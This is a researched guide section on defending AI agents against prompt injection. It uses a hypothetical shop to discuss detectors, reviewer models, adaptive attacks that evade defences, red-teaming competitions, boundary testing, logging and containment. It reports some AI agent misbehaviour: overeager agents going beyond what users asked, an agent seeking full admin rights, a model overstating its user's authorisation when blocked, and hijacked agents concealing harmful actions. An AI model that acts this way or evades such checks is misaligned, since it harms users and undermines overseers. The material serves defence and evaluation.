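Some developers train the model itself to resist attacks by following an *instruction hierarchy*, a ranking of sources that determines which one takes priority when the developer's standing instructions conflict with text from users or third parties. During training, they give the model many such conflicts and reward responses that follow the higher-ranking source.

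Training changes the agent's own model, so it works wherever the model runs and needs no second program. But a company that rents the model can't adjust the training, and untrusted text still goes into the same prompt as everything else. A filter is a separate program, so the company can add one to any model, make it stricter or replace it, and keep a record of what it flagged. It can also remove text before the model processes it.

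Filters often have too little context. "Please refund this order" is ordinary in a customer's message but suspicious in a supplier's invoice. The agent's model has the whole conversation, so it may be better able to tell the difference.

### Misses and false alarms

A stricter detector misses fewer attacks but blocks more harmless work. Anthropic has published figures for both kinds of error in Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions. The first stage of the review gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second stage reconsiders only the actions the first flagged, and reasons step by step before deciding.

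Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. It also used 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted:

| Stages in use | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data-theft attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

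The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but roughly triples the misses. Because the test included only 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

If the shop's email detector had these rates and checked 10,000 emails a day, it would hold back about 850 harmless emails a day at the stricter setting and about 40 at the milder one. In the earlier example, 1 email in 100,000 hijacked the agent, or one every ten days. For each such email, staff would have to check about 8,500 harmless ones at the stricter setting or 400 at the milder one, and they would probably stop reading closely long before the real attack arrived.

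### Attackers who adapt

Measured error rates also depend on who is attacking. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences' designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues instead used *adaptive* attackers, who keep revising an attack to suit the particular defence until it works:

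| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt to keep the model on its task | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, over 90% for the others |
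| A hidden test for signs of hijacking | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

MetaSecAlign shows how misleading a fixed test can be. Its designers reported that 2% of the standard attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against it. Adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time in the same simulated tasks.

Designers had usually tested their defences with a fixed collection of attacks that had worked on earlier models, and some had built the defences from similar examples. A good score on such a test shows that the defence handles attacks like those, but a real attacker can write new ones. Other designers did run automated attacks, but these were general-purpose, had small computing budgets and weren't tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues conclude that no experiment of this kind can prove a defence robust. The most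 that testing can show is that a serious attempt to break the defence failed.

The team's attackers had advantages that a dishonest customer would lack. They had plenty of computing power, and in the detector tests they saw the detector's confidence score after each attempt, whereas somebody emailing the shop might learn only whether the attack had worked. However, human testers also succeeded in every case the team evaluated, even with limited information about the system. The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed.

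Adding more detectors may help less than their individual miss rates suggest. Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were unrelated, but an attacker looks for wording that gets past both. Nasr and colleagues got past several detectors used together. Many of their successful texts didn't look malicious, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also reject a lot of ordinary messages. The researchers still consider detectors useful against careless or unskilled attackers.

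### The newest figures for current models

Models have become much harder to hijack since that study. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the report published with the model) lists no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

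Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it reports, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that resistance to injection has also improved in Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model for quick, repetitive jobs.

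A comparison in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) separates the model's resistance from the effect of a reviewer. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios ten times each on Claude Code and on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A successful attack could have stolen data, committed fraud or obtained someone's password:

| Agent and model | Permission setting | Attacks that succeeded |
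|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | No permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |

Removing the permission checks made little difference to Claude's resistance to attacks in this test, so nearly all of that resistance came from the models themselves. For GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that succeeded without it.

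The comparison between companies needs some caution. Anthropic paid for the test and chose to publish it, and OpenAI had already released a newer version of Auto-review by then. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection for both products, so the test left out each company's built-in browser protections.

More importantly, the attackers didn't adapt to the models they faced. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7, so this was another fixed test of the kind that Nasr and colleagues criticise. Even for these attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4% if the 720 attempts, all of which failed, were independent. The uncertainty is larger because the attempts covered only 72 different scenarios.

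An attacker can also keep trying, and needs only the shop's email address to do so. VentureBeat reports figures from a system card that Anthropic released in February 2026, when its models were weaker. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attack had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

These results are good evidence that an off-the-shelf attack on a recent Claude model will usually fail. They don't show how well a determined attacker would do against the same model. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved.

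### When a person's approval helps

Human approval works best for actions that are rare, consequential and easy to understand. Suppose the shop's agent needs permission from the head of customer service for any refund over $100. A few requests arrive each day, each showing the order, the amount and the receiving account, taken from the shop's records instead of the agent's summary. The manager can look at the customer's photo of the kettle or phone the customer. If the shop instead asked the manager to approve every database lookup, the important requests would arrive among hundreds of trivial ones.

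Most of the evidence on what happens when people face too many approval requests comes from coding agents. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code's users approved 93% of requests, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, which may make it easier to assess than a single command. Some users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

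Anthropic tested attention more directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Fatigue explains only part of the result, since about five in six testers approved the command even early on. They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so people protecting their own company's database might be more careful, though the experiment doesn't show by how much.

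Frequent approval requests also encourage people to switch the checks off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry group, calls this problem "control fatigue" and warns that it can turn a well-meant safeguard into "security theater". Waiting for approval also removes much of the speed that makes agents useful. The group recommends that, instead of approving every action, people set rules for which data an agent may use, which actions are forbidden, and what level of risk requires a person's decision. People would intervene directly in high-risk or unusual events. A system that summarises news needs less intervention than one that makes payments.

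The Frontier Model Forum adds that checking every output becomes impractical when several agents work in parallel and influence one another. It does not settle whether approvals that people click through create only an "illusion of oversight".

Isolation can reduce the number of approval requests, because an agent in a sandbox can run many commands without being able to damage anything outside it. Anthropic notes that somebody has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and that a task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

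There are still good reasons to keep a person involved in some decisions. The person who gave the agent its task knows what they meant by it, which may not be clear from the text. They can also check facts outside the system, for example by phoning a supplier whose bank details have changed. Somebody also has to answer for the result, and the Coalition for Secure AI wants companies to agree on who is accountable before they choose a model or start building.

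### Models that approve actions in a person's place

Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans since August 2026, so a reviewer model makes decisions that users used to make. The agent can read files and edit those inside its project without review. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewer. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions.

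The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's requests. Anthropic removes tool results, which could contain planted instructions, and the agent's own explanations, which could persuade the reviewer to approve something harmful. Experience with Claude Mythos 5.1 gives some support for removing the explanations. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card, the model sometimes overstated what its user had authorised when a permission check blocked it.

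Published miss rates for this reviewer vary widely:

| Actions tested | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands from the experiment with 1,053 testers | 11% (the testers missed 86.4%) |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | 12%, then 7% after improvements |
| 52 real overeager actions, in an earlier test | 17% |
| 128 ambiguous requests in managing software systems | 81% |

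In the first of these tests, the model reviewer blocked 800 commands that people had approved, while people blocked only six that the reviewer had allowed. Having a tester check everything after the reviewer would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The model is clearly better than people at catching obvious dangers in a long session.

The 81% figure comes from a separate stress test, described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The test used deliberately ambiguous requests, so the figure isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work. The agent also made many of the risky changes by editing files in its project. These edits never reached the reviewer, so its measured accuracy doesn't cover them. Anthropic exempts such edits because users can inspect them through version control, but an edit to a settings file can still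 change a live system.

In most of the missed overeager actions that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic couldn't fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions without unacceptable trade-offs. An attentive user has an advantage in these cases because they know what they agreed to.

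Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This favours the reviewer, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own setting and may have used auto mode for different work, and because another model graded the harm.

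### Protecting a highly sensitive asset

None of these results would justify relying on a detector, a reviewer model or a tired employee as the only protection for the shop's 200,000 customer records. Suppose a detector misses just 1 attack in 1,000. If an attacker sends 1,000 different emails and each has an independent chance of success, the probability that at least one works is:

*1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%*

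Real attempts aren't independent. Some systems resist the same attack however often it's repeated, while an attacker who learns from each failure may succeed more often than the formula implies. Either way, one success could expose the whole list unless the lookup limit restricts each email to one record.

Enforced limits can also fail, as the payment check did when it accepted `NaN`, but once a programmer corrects the comparison, the same input won't get through again. Retraining a detector after a miss makes similar attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't rule out the next variation. Designs such as CaMeL avoid this problem by restricting what planted text can affect, whether or not anyone recognises it.

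Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends running auto mode in isolated environments, and the company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In Help Net Security's *LLM agent security needs more than guardrails* (2026), Madhu Shashanka, chief scientist at the data-security vendor Concentric AI, says that controls on a model's behaviour reduce bad outcomes but never eliminate them. Shashanka also recommends requiring human approval for irreversible actions. Concentric AI sells data controls, but the measured miss rates independently support Shashanka's first point.

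A detector may be enough by itself when the worst outcome is minor. The shop could reasonably use one to look for rude replies, or for planted instructions in an agent that can only quote the returns policy.

Judgement by a detector or a person is most useful for actions that enforced limits have to allow. A payment limit doesn't check whether anyone asked the invoice agent to renew a subscription, but a reviewer that compares the action with the user's request might catch a renewal nobody asked for. Inside Anthropic, a user asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The reviewer blocked the action because it didn't match the user's request. A detector could also reduce the number of small refund frauds that stay below the shop's cap.

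Software can enforce an approval requirement even though the decision to approve depends on judgement. The payment company could hold every refund over $100 until the head of customer service approved it through an account that the agent couldn't use. A hijacked agent couldn't bypass this approval, though it could still send the head of customer service a misleading request.

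## Testing the controls and watching the agent in use

The shop's programmers have to test each control before relying on it, and keep watching the agent once customers are using it, because somebody may have mistyped a setting or forgotten a second route to the customer records. The tests should confirm that the lookup tool returns only one customer's record and that the payment company holds every refund over $100 for approval.

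### Testing the model and testing the limit

Suppose a tester hides an instruction in an order's delivery notes, asking the agent to reveal another customer's address, and the agent ignores it. This is mildly good news about the model, but it reveals nothing about the lookup limit, because the model never requested the other record. There are four possible results:

| | The model requests the other record | The model doesn't request it |
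|---|---|---|
| The limit works | The tool refuses, and nothing leaks | Nothing leaks |
| The limit is broken | The address leaks | Nothing leaks, and nobody notices the fault |

A tester can tell whether a limit works only when the model makes a request that the limit should block. As models become more resistant to attacks, they will make fewer of these requests during tests, and a broken limit could go unnoticed until a new attack gets through.

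The shop can avoid this problem by testing the tools without the model. In a *boundary test*, a programmer sends requests directly to a tool with the agent's own credentials, as if an attacker fully controlled the model. The lookup tool should return the record of the customer in the conversation and refuse requests for another customer's record, for all records, or for a blank customer number. The refund tool should pay a $100 refund and hold one for $100.01. The programmer should also try a negative amount, `NaN`, and two refunds for the same order sent at the same moment, since a careless check might let both refunds through.

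OpenAI distinguishes an attempted action from its completed impact, and advises keeping evidence of both. The tester should therefore look for the effect where it would happen. For a refund, that means checking the payment company's records, because money may have moved even if the scaffolding returned an error message.

Ordinary software usually gives the same answer to the same request, so passing a boundary test once is good evidence about that request until someone changes the code or settings. It is little evidence about requests that nobody tried.

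The shop should run these tests on a copy of its system with made-up customers. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026) recommends that both people and AI systems attack the controls before an organisation uses them. It recommends using AI attackers only where they couldn't harm critical systems if they exceeded their instructions. The three US agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but they say companies using such agents may also benefit. They also advise designing controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations, even without an outside attacker.

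### Testing tools together

Even if every tool passes its own boundary tests, two of them used together can still leak data. OpenAI wants teams to treat tests of these combinations as seriously as any other security test.

An assistant with 40 tools has 780 possible pairs of tools, which is too many to test by hand. The team can shorten the list by testing only pairs in which one tool can read sensitive data and the other can send data out. With ten tools that read sensitive data and four others that send data out, the team has 40 pairs to test.

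For each route, the tester can plant a made-up customer record with an unusual name, read it with one tool, try to send it out with another, and search for the name at the destination. In the shop, the destinations include the chat window, the description field on a refund, and any web address the agent can open.

Some routes pass through a place where the agent stores data. The agent could save the made-up customer's address as a note, which no rule forbids, then include the note in its reply to a different customer the next week. A test of the direct route from the lookup tool to the chat window would miss this because the address passes through the agent's memory. The team should therefore treat any place where the agent can store data, including messages to other agents, as both a destination and a source.

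### How little one passed test proves

The model needs testing too, because the enforced limits still allow some harmful actions. Its output varies, so passing a test once proves very little, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose that a model's true failure rate is *p*, and that each test is independent of the others. The chance of *n* passes in a row is then:

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with *n* passes, set this chance to 5%. For a small *p*, the result is approximately:

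*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

If the failure rate were any higher than that, a perfect run would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The approximation is poor for very small numbers of tests, so the first two rows below use the exact formula:

| Tests passed with no failures | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
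| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Repeated runs of the same test aren't necessarily independent. The upper limit of 0.4% for attacks on Claude Code, for example, treats all 720 attempts as independent. If all ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way, there were effectively only 72 tests, and the limit rises to about 4%.

The same reasoning applies after a repair. An attack that works half the time has a 50% chance of failing on the next try even if the programmers fixed nothing. Five failures in a row would happen by luck only about 3% of the time, so the team should repeat the attack at least five times before calling the problem solved.

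### Attackers who choose their own tests

The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test, but attackers have good reason to try something else. Early experiments by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, show how large the difference can be. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

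CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and messaging tasks. The model is two years old, so these rates don't describe current agents, but a company that had relied on the older attacks would have underestimated the risk about sevenfold.

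CAISI also repeated attacks 25 times for each of five malicious tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, every attack would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts. Some attacks must therefore have failed every time, while others needed only a few more tries. The five tasks also differed greatly in harm, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. CAISI recommends checking the success rate for each task as well as the average. For the shop, a 2% chance of leaking customer records matters more than a 20% chance of a silly reply.

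### A public competition

*Red-teaming* means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan worked with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers to run a three-week public red-teaming competition with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, which CAISI helped analyse.

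The competition had 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Participants controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and its reply didn't reveal this to the user. Software checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

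The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed at least once, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 still failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. At a rate of 0.5%, a company that made only 200 attempts would have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none succeed.

For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. Participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked, so the organisers could not have made any of these models safe just by waiting for that to happen.

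Dziemian and colleagues call their attack success rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants saw the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. But each attack had only one turn, and a real attacker might build up to the harmful action over several. The rates are therefore not estimates of how often attacks succeed in real use. The research team included staff of companies whose models were in the competition, although participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

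The results can also help in choosing a model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more capable models were not consistently more resistant to attack. Attacks that worked on strong models tended to work on weaker ones too. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks taken from the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A company that tests only with attacks collected from weak models may therefore overestimate its agent's security.

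Gray Swan has since repeated the competition with newer models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the developer Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026. It also describes a three-week public contest with large prizes for hijacking production agents, including the software around the model. This contest is more relevant to a buyer, because a company deploys the whole system. The shop would still have to test the limits it sets, since no public contest covers its refund tool.

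### What to log

Users can't be relied on to report a successful attack if the agent's reply hides it. The shop therefore needs records from the scaffolding and the tools, and shouldn't depend on the agent's own account of what it did. OpenAI gives a minimum list of what to collect. For one refund, the shop's log might contain:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who started the task, which agent ran it and which task it was | Customer 2093, customer-service agent, task 5518 |
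| Relevant context and policy, with sensitive content reduced or removed | References to two messages and one saved note; version 12 of the refund rules |
| Action and destination | Refund of $80 to the card that paid for the order |
| Approvals and checks | Order belongs to customer; amount needs no approval |
| Result | The payment company paid $80 |
| Link to other security records | The payment company's transaction number |

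The task number ties the refund to a person. The scaffolding creates it when the customer logs in and attaches it to every request the agent makes, so the lookup and refund tools record the same number. The model shouldn't supply the number, because a hijacked model could give somebody else's. If the agent passes work to another agent, it has to pass on the number too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe several agents approving a payment together, with fragmented logs that make it hard to tell which one caused a mistake.

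A task number shows whose task led to the refund, but not whether that person wanted it. If instructions in a supplier's invoice hijack the shop's invoice agent, the payment will carry the clerk's task number. Investigators can clear the clerk only if the log also shows that the agent read the invoice just before requesting the payment. For refunds over $100, the log should separately record the approval by the head of customer service.

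The agent must not be able to change its logs. The agencies recommend running agents in environments where the agents have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it. They also warn that agent logs are large, repetitive and hard to search. The shop can start with a few alerts for events that should be rare, such as an agent requesting other customers' records. Even if the tool refuses every such request, the attempts may mean that somebody is looking for a way in. If the agent started making these requests by itself and came close to getting around the shop's controls, NIST, NSA and CISA would call it a near-miss.

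Guidance on this work is still incomplete. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed monitoring and evidence collection among areas for future work.

### The log as a sensitive asset

Investigators often need the text an agent was working from to explain why it did something. For the shop, that text includes customers' names, addresses and complaints, and occasionally a card number that a customer typed by mistake. At 10,000 emails a day, a log that keeps everything for 90 days would hold 900,000 emails, along with the records the agent looked up to answer them. A thief who got into the log could read all of this without having to get around the lookup limit.

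The log therefore belongs in the shop's inventory of assets, with an owner, a short list of people who can read it, and a rating as high as that of the most sensitive data in it. OpenAI advises keeping references and details of decisions but as little of the content as possible, and notes that storing prompts can create privacy obligations. With a copilot, the logged text may also include employees' private messages.

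Removing all the text would protect privacy, but then nobody might be able to find the instruction that hijacked the agent. One compromise is to keep entries like those in the table for a year, and the full text for perhaps 30 days, stored separately, encrypted, and used only in an investigation. An attack that nobody notices for two months would then be harder to explain, and the shop has to decide whether to accept that.

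Logged text is still untrusted. If the shop uses an AI agent to search its logs, an instruction planted in last week's email could hijack that agent too, so the agent should have no way to send data out.

### Stopping an agent and revoking its access

If an alert shows that the customer-service agent is issuing refunds nobody asked for, stopping the agent may not end the refunds, because an attacker who has copied its payment key can go on issuing them. If only that key is revoked, the payment company may still complete refunds it has already accepted, and the agent can go on reading customers' records through its other key.

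The shop therefore has to stop the agent, revoke both keys, and cancel any pending refunds. Then it should try the old keys to confirm they no longer work, and check the payment company's records for refunds that went through. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise call for verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work.

Shutting down everything is sometimes unnecessary. OpenAI recommends revoking the narrowest affected access. If the problem were confined to the refund tool, the shop could switch off refunds and let the agent keep answering questions. Good logs make this possible. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that organisations that cannot see how far an incident has spread may suspend far more of the system than they need to.

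These decisions are hard to make in a hurry. Saul (2026), who heads Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, advises listing an agent's keys, roles and delegated tokens beforehand, and working out what the company can isolate without breaking its live systems. OpenAI recommends drills before giving agents broad autonomy, including one with a compromised tool and one with an attempted transfer of sensitive data. During a drill, the shop could time how long it takes to stop refunds. If the answer is twenty minutes, the cap on total refunds has to limit the loss for at least that long.

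### When to reopen the threat model

A test result describes the system on the day of the test. The team should go back to the threat model whenever a change could alter what the agent can do or who can influence it:

| Change | Example in the shop | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool, or a new power in an old one | The lookup tool gains a search by postcode | Its limits, and its combinations with other tools |
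| A new data source | The agent starts reading product reviews | Who can write to the source, and which actions that text could lead to |
| A new model | The shop switches to a cheaper one | Resistance to attacks, including new ones written for that model |
| More autonomy | Refunds need approval only above $500 instead of $100 | The most harm the agent can do before anybody else decides |
| A new place to run | The agent moves from a server to staff laptops | The files, credentials and networks within its reach |

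Some of these changes happen without any decision by the shop. When a supplier's update adds a power to a tool, OpenAI recommends blocking that power until the tool's owner has reviewed it. A model provider may also replace one version of a model with another. The shop can ask for a fixed version, or rerun its attack tests on a schedule if the provider doesn't offer one. The boundary tests didn't involve the model, so their results still hold after the model changes if the tools and settings stay the same.

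## What controls cost in usefulness and speed

Every limit on an agent can block useful work as well as attacks, and rechecking the agent after every change takes staff time. People also have to wait for reviews and approvals. If the head of customer service is ill, for example, customers owed large refunds have to wait for approval. Staff may switch to unapproved tools when the approved ones are too restricted, which is also a security problem because the company's limits don't apply to tools it doesn't know about.

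### Tasks the agent can no longer do

Researchers can measure lost tasks fairly directly by giving an agent the same work with and without a control. In the tests on simulated tasks described earlier, the loss ranged from about one percentage point with ToolFence to 34 points with FIDES. A company's own loss could be quite different. To estimate it, the company could take a hundred tasks its agent did last month and count how many a proposed limit would have blocked.

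A limit's effect on usefulness also depends on which tasks it blocks. The lookup limit hardly makes the shop's customer-service agent less useful, because customers rarely have a good reason to ask about somebody else's order. But a rule against acting on outside documents would stop the invoice agent from doing its only job, and the clerk might have to take over again.

CyberArk's *Illusion of control* argues that requiring human approval for everything important and banning high-risk tasks removes most of an agent's business value. CyberArk sells access controls, so it has a commercial reason to prefer them to manual approval. The claim is plausible for an agent that only makes payments, but less so for one that drafts replies, because the draft saves most of the writing time even if a person has to send it.

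### Waiting for reviews and approvals

Delays can grow quickly when requests arrive faster than people can review them. Suppose a company's security team can review five new agents a week and staff propose eight. The backlog grows by three a week and reaches 78 agents after half a year, so the next request waits more than 15 weeks. The team can add reviewers, review each agent less thoroughly, or let some agents through without a review.

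*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company that faced this choice with its code. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they merged into the product within twelve months. The paper analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

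Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. He and colleagues estimate that each developer's own use of AI accounts for roughly a 1.5-fold increase. The rest of the gain reached all developers at about the same time, so they can't tell how much of it came from AI. Over the same period, the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The company coped mainly by automating reviews:

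| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer went on writing about three commented reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. The number of changes that no person reviewed grew much faster than the percentages suggest, because the total was growing too:

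*3.1 × (32% ÷ 11%) ≈ 9*

By this rough calculation, about nine times as many changes went through without any human review.

The available measures of quality did not get worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow a merged AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out some loss of quality.

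The study provides even less evidence about security, because it didn't measure security flaws or incidents. Developers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem, and software that lacks a permission check can work normally for honest customers for years. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and didn't limit developers' spending on AI tools. The results therefore don't show whether the thinner review was safe, only that a company can reach a speed target while its checks weaken, and that counting merged changes won't reveal the weakening. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any output target.

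The study also found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to merging than other changes by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. These were ordinary code reviews, so the result doesn't show how long a security review would take.

Automating reviews may not be enough to clear the queue. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Developers who used AI for reviewing reported no less difficulty keeping up than other developers. This is only a correlation, and developers with the longest queues may be the most likely to try AI. The developers found it more useful when their organisation gave them time and support for reviewing, and when authors checked their changes more before submitting them.

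Organizations disagree about whether people need to review code. Newman and colleagues note that the software company StrongDM tells its agents that humans must not review code, while guidelines from OWASP and the Debian operating-system project require human review of every pull request.

### Whether review prevents harm

Older research gives some reason to keep people involved. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes a study by Thompson and Wagner, who found that code review appears to reduce security problems. The effect was related to how much of the code people reviewed and how actively they discussed it. Both declined at the company that He and colleagues studied. Thompson and Wagner's study predates AI reviewers, so it can't show how well AI reviewers replace people.

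Review also misses many security defects. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021), a study of Google's Chromium OS, notes that mandatory reviews stop a significant number of them, but that projects with such reviews still report many after release.

*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) uses an economic model to analyse the choice between releasing software early and testing it longer. In the model, waiting loses a company sales but leaves fewer flaws, and each extra week of testing removes fewer than the last. These diminishing returns are assumed rather than measured, but the assumption is reasonable. The shop would probably gain more from spending a first day on its refund tool than a tenth day on its lookup tool.

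This research is about flaws in code. The incidents a review prevents are harder to count because they never happen. A company could get some evidence by comparing release dates and later incidents across similar teams with different review rules.

### Staff who use unapproved tools

The use of AI tools without an employer's approval is often called *shadow AI*. The best evidence on how common it is comes from academic research. In the largest study, researchers at Melbourne Business School worked with the consultancy KPMG to survey 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025, according to TechInformed. More than 32,000 of them were workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, report that 44% of employees in the study admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided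 revealing their AI use.

Those figures don't show whether strict rules caused the behaviour, but interviews give a better idea of people's reasons. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 managers and specialists at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations for *From Frontier to Shadow AI*. The researchers work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and don't sell security products. Interviewees at 26 of the organisations described unapproved AI use as common. They said that staff mostly wanted to save time on writing and research, and that approved tools had arrived late or did less than public ones.

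One organisation reported no unapproved AI use and credited this to blocking tools early and thoroughly. But its managers had little way of knowing what staff did on their own phones, and several interviewees at other organisations warned that blocking pushes people onto personal devices. Many organisations preferred to offer an approved tool, and some blocked public tools only once an approved one was available. Interviewees said this reduced unapproved use but didn't end it.

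This evidence is mainly about chatbots. None of the 27 organisations had seen unapproved agents, although the interviewees were mostly senior and might not know about them. Evidence that staff install agents without approval comes mostly from vendors. Canale and Soulis cite one vendor's finding that about half of nearly 10,000 developer environments had at least one Model Context Protocol connector, and that some were missing from the company's inventory.

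Canale and Soulis argue that unapproved agents could spread faster than earlier unapproved software, because an agent can write scripts and set up further tools that nobody approved either. Suppose that every 100 such tools in a company lead to 20 more each month, and the company finds and removes 10. The number of tools would double in just over seven months. If the company removed 25 instead, the number would shrink. The argument depends on the real rates, which nobody has measured.

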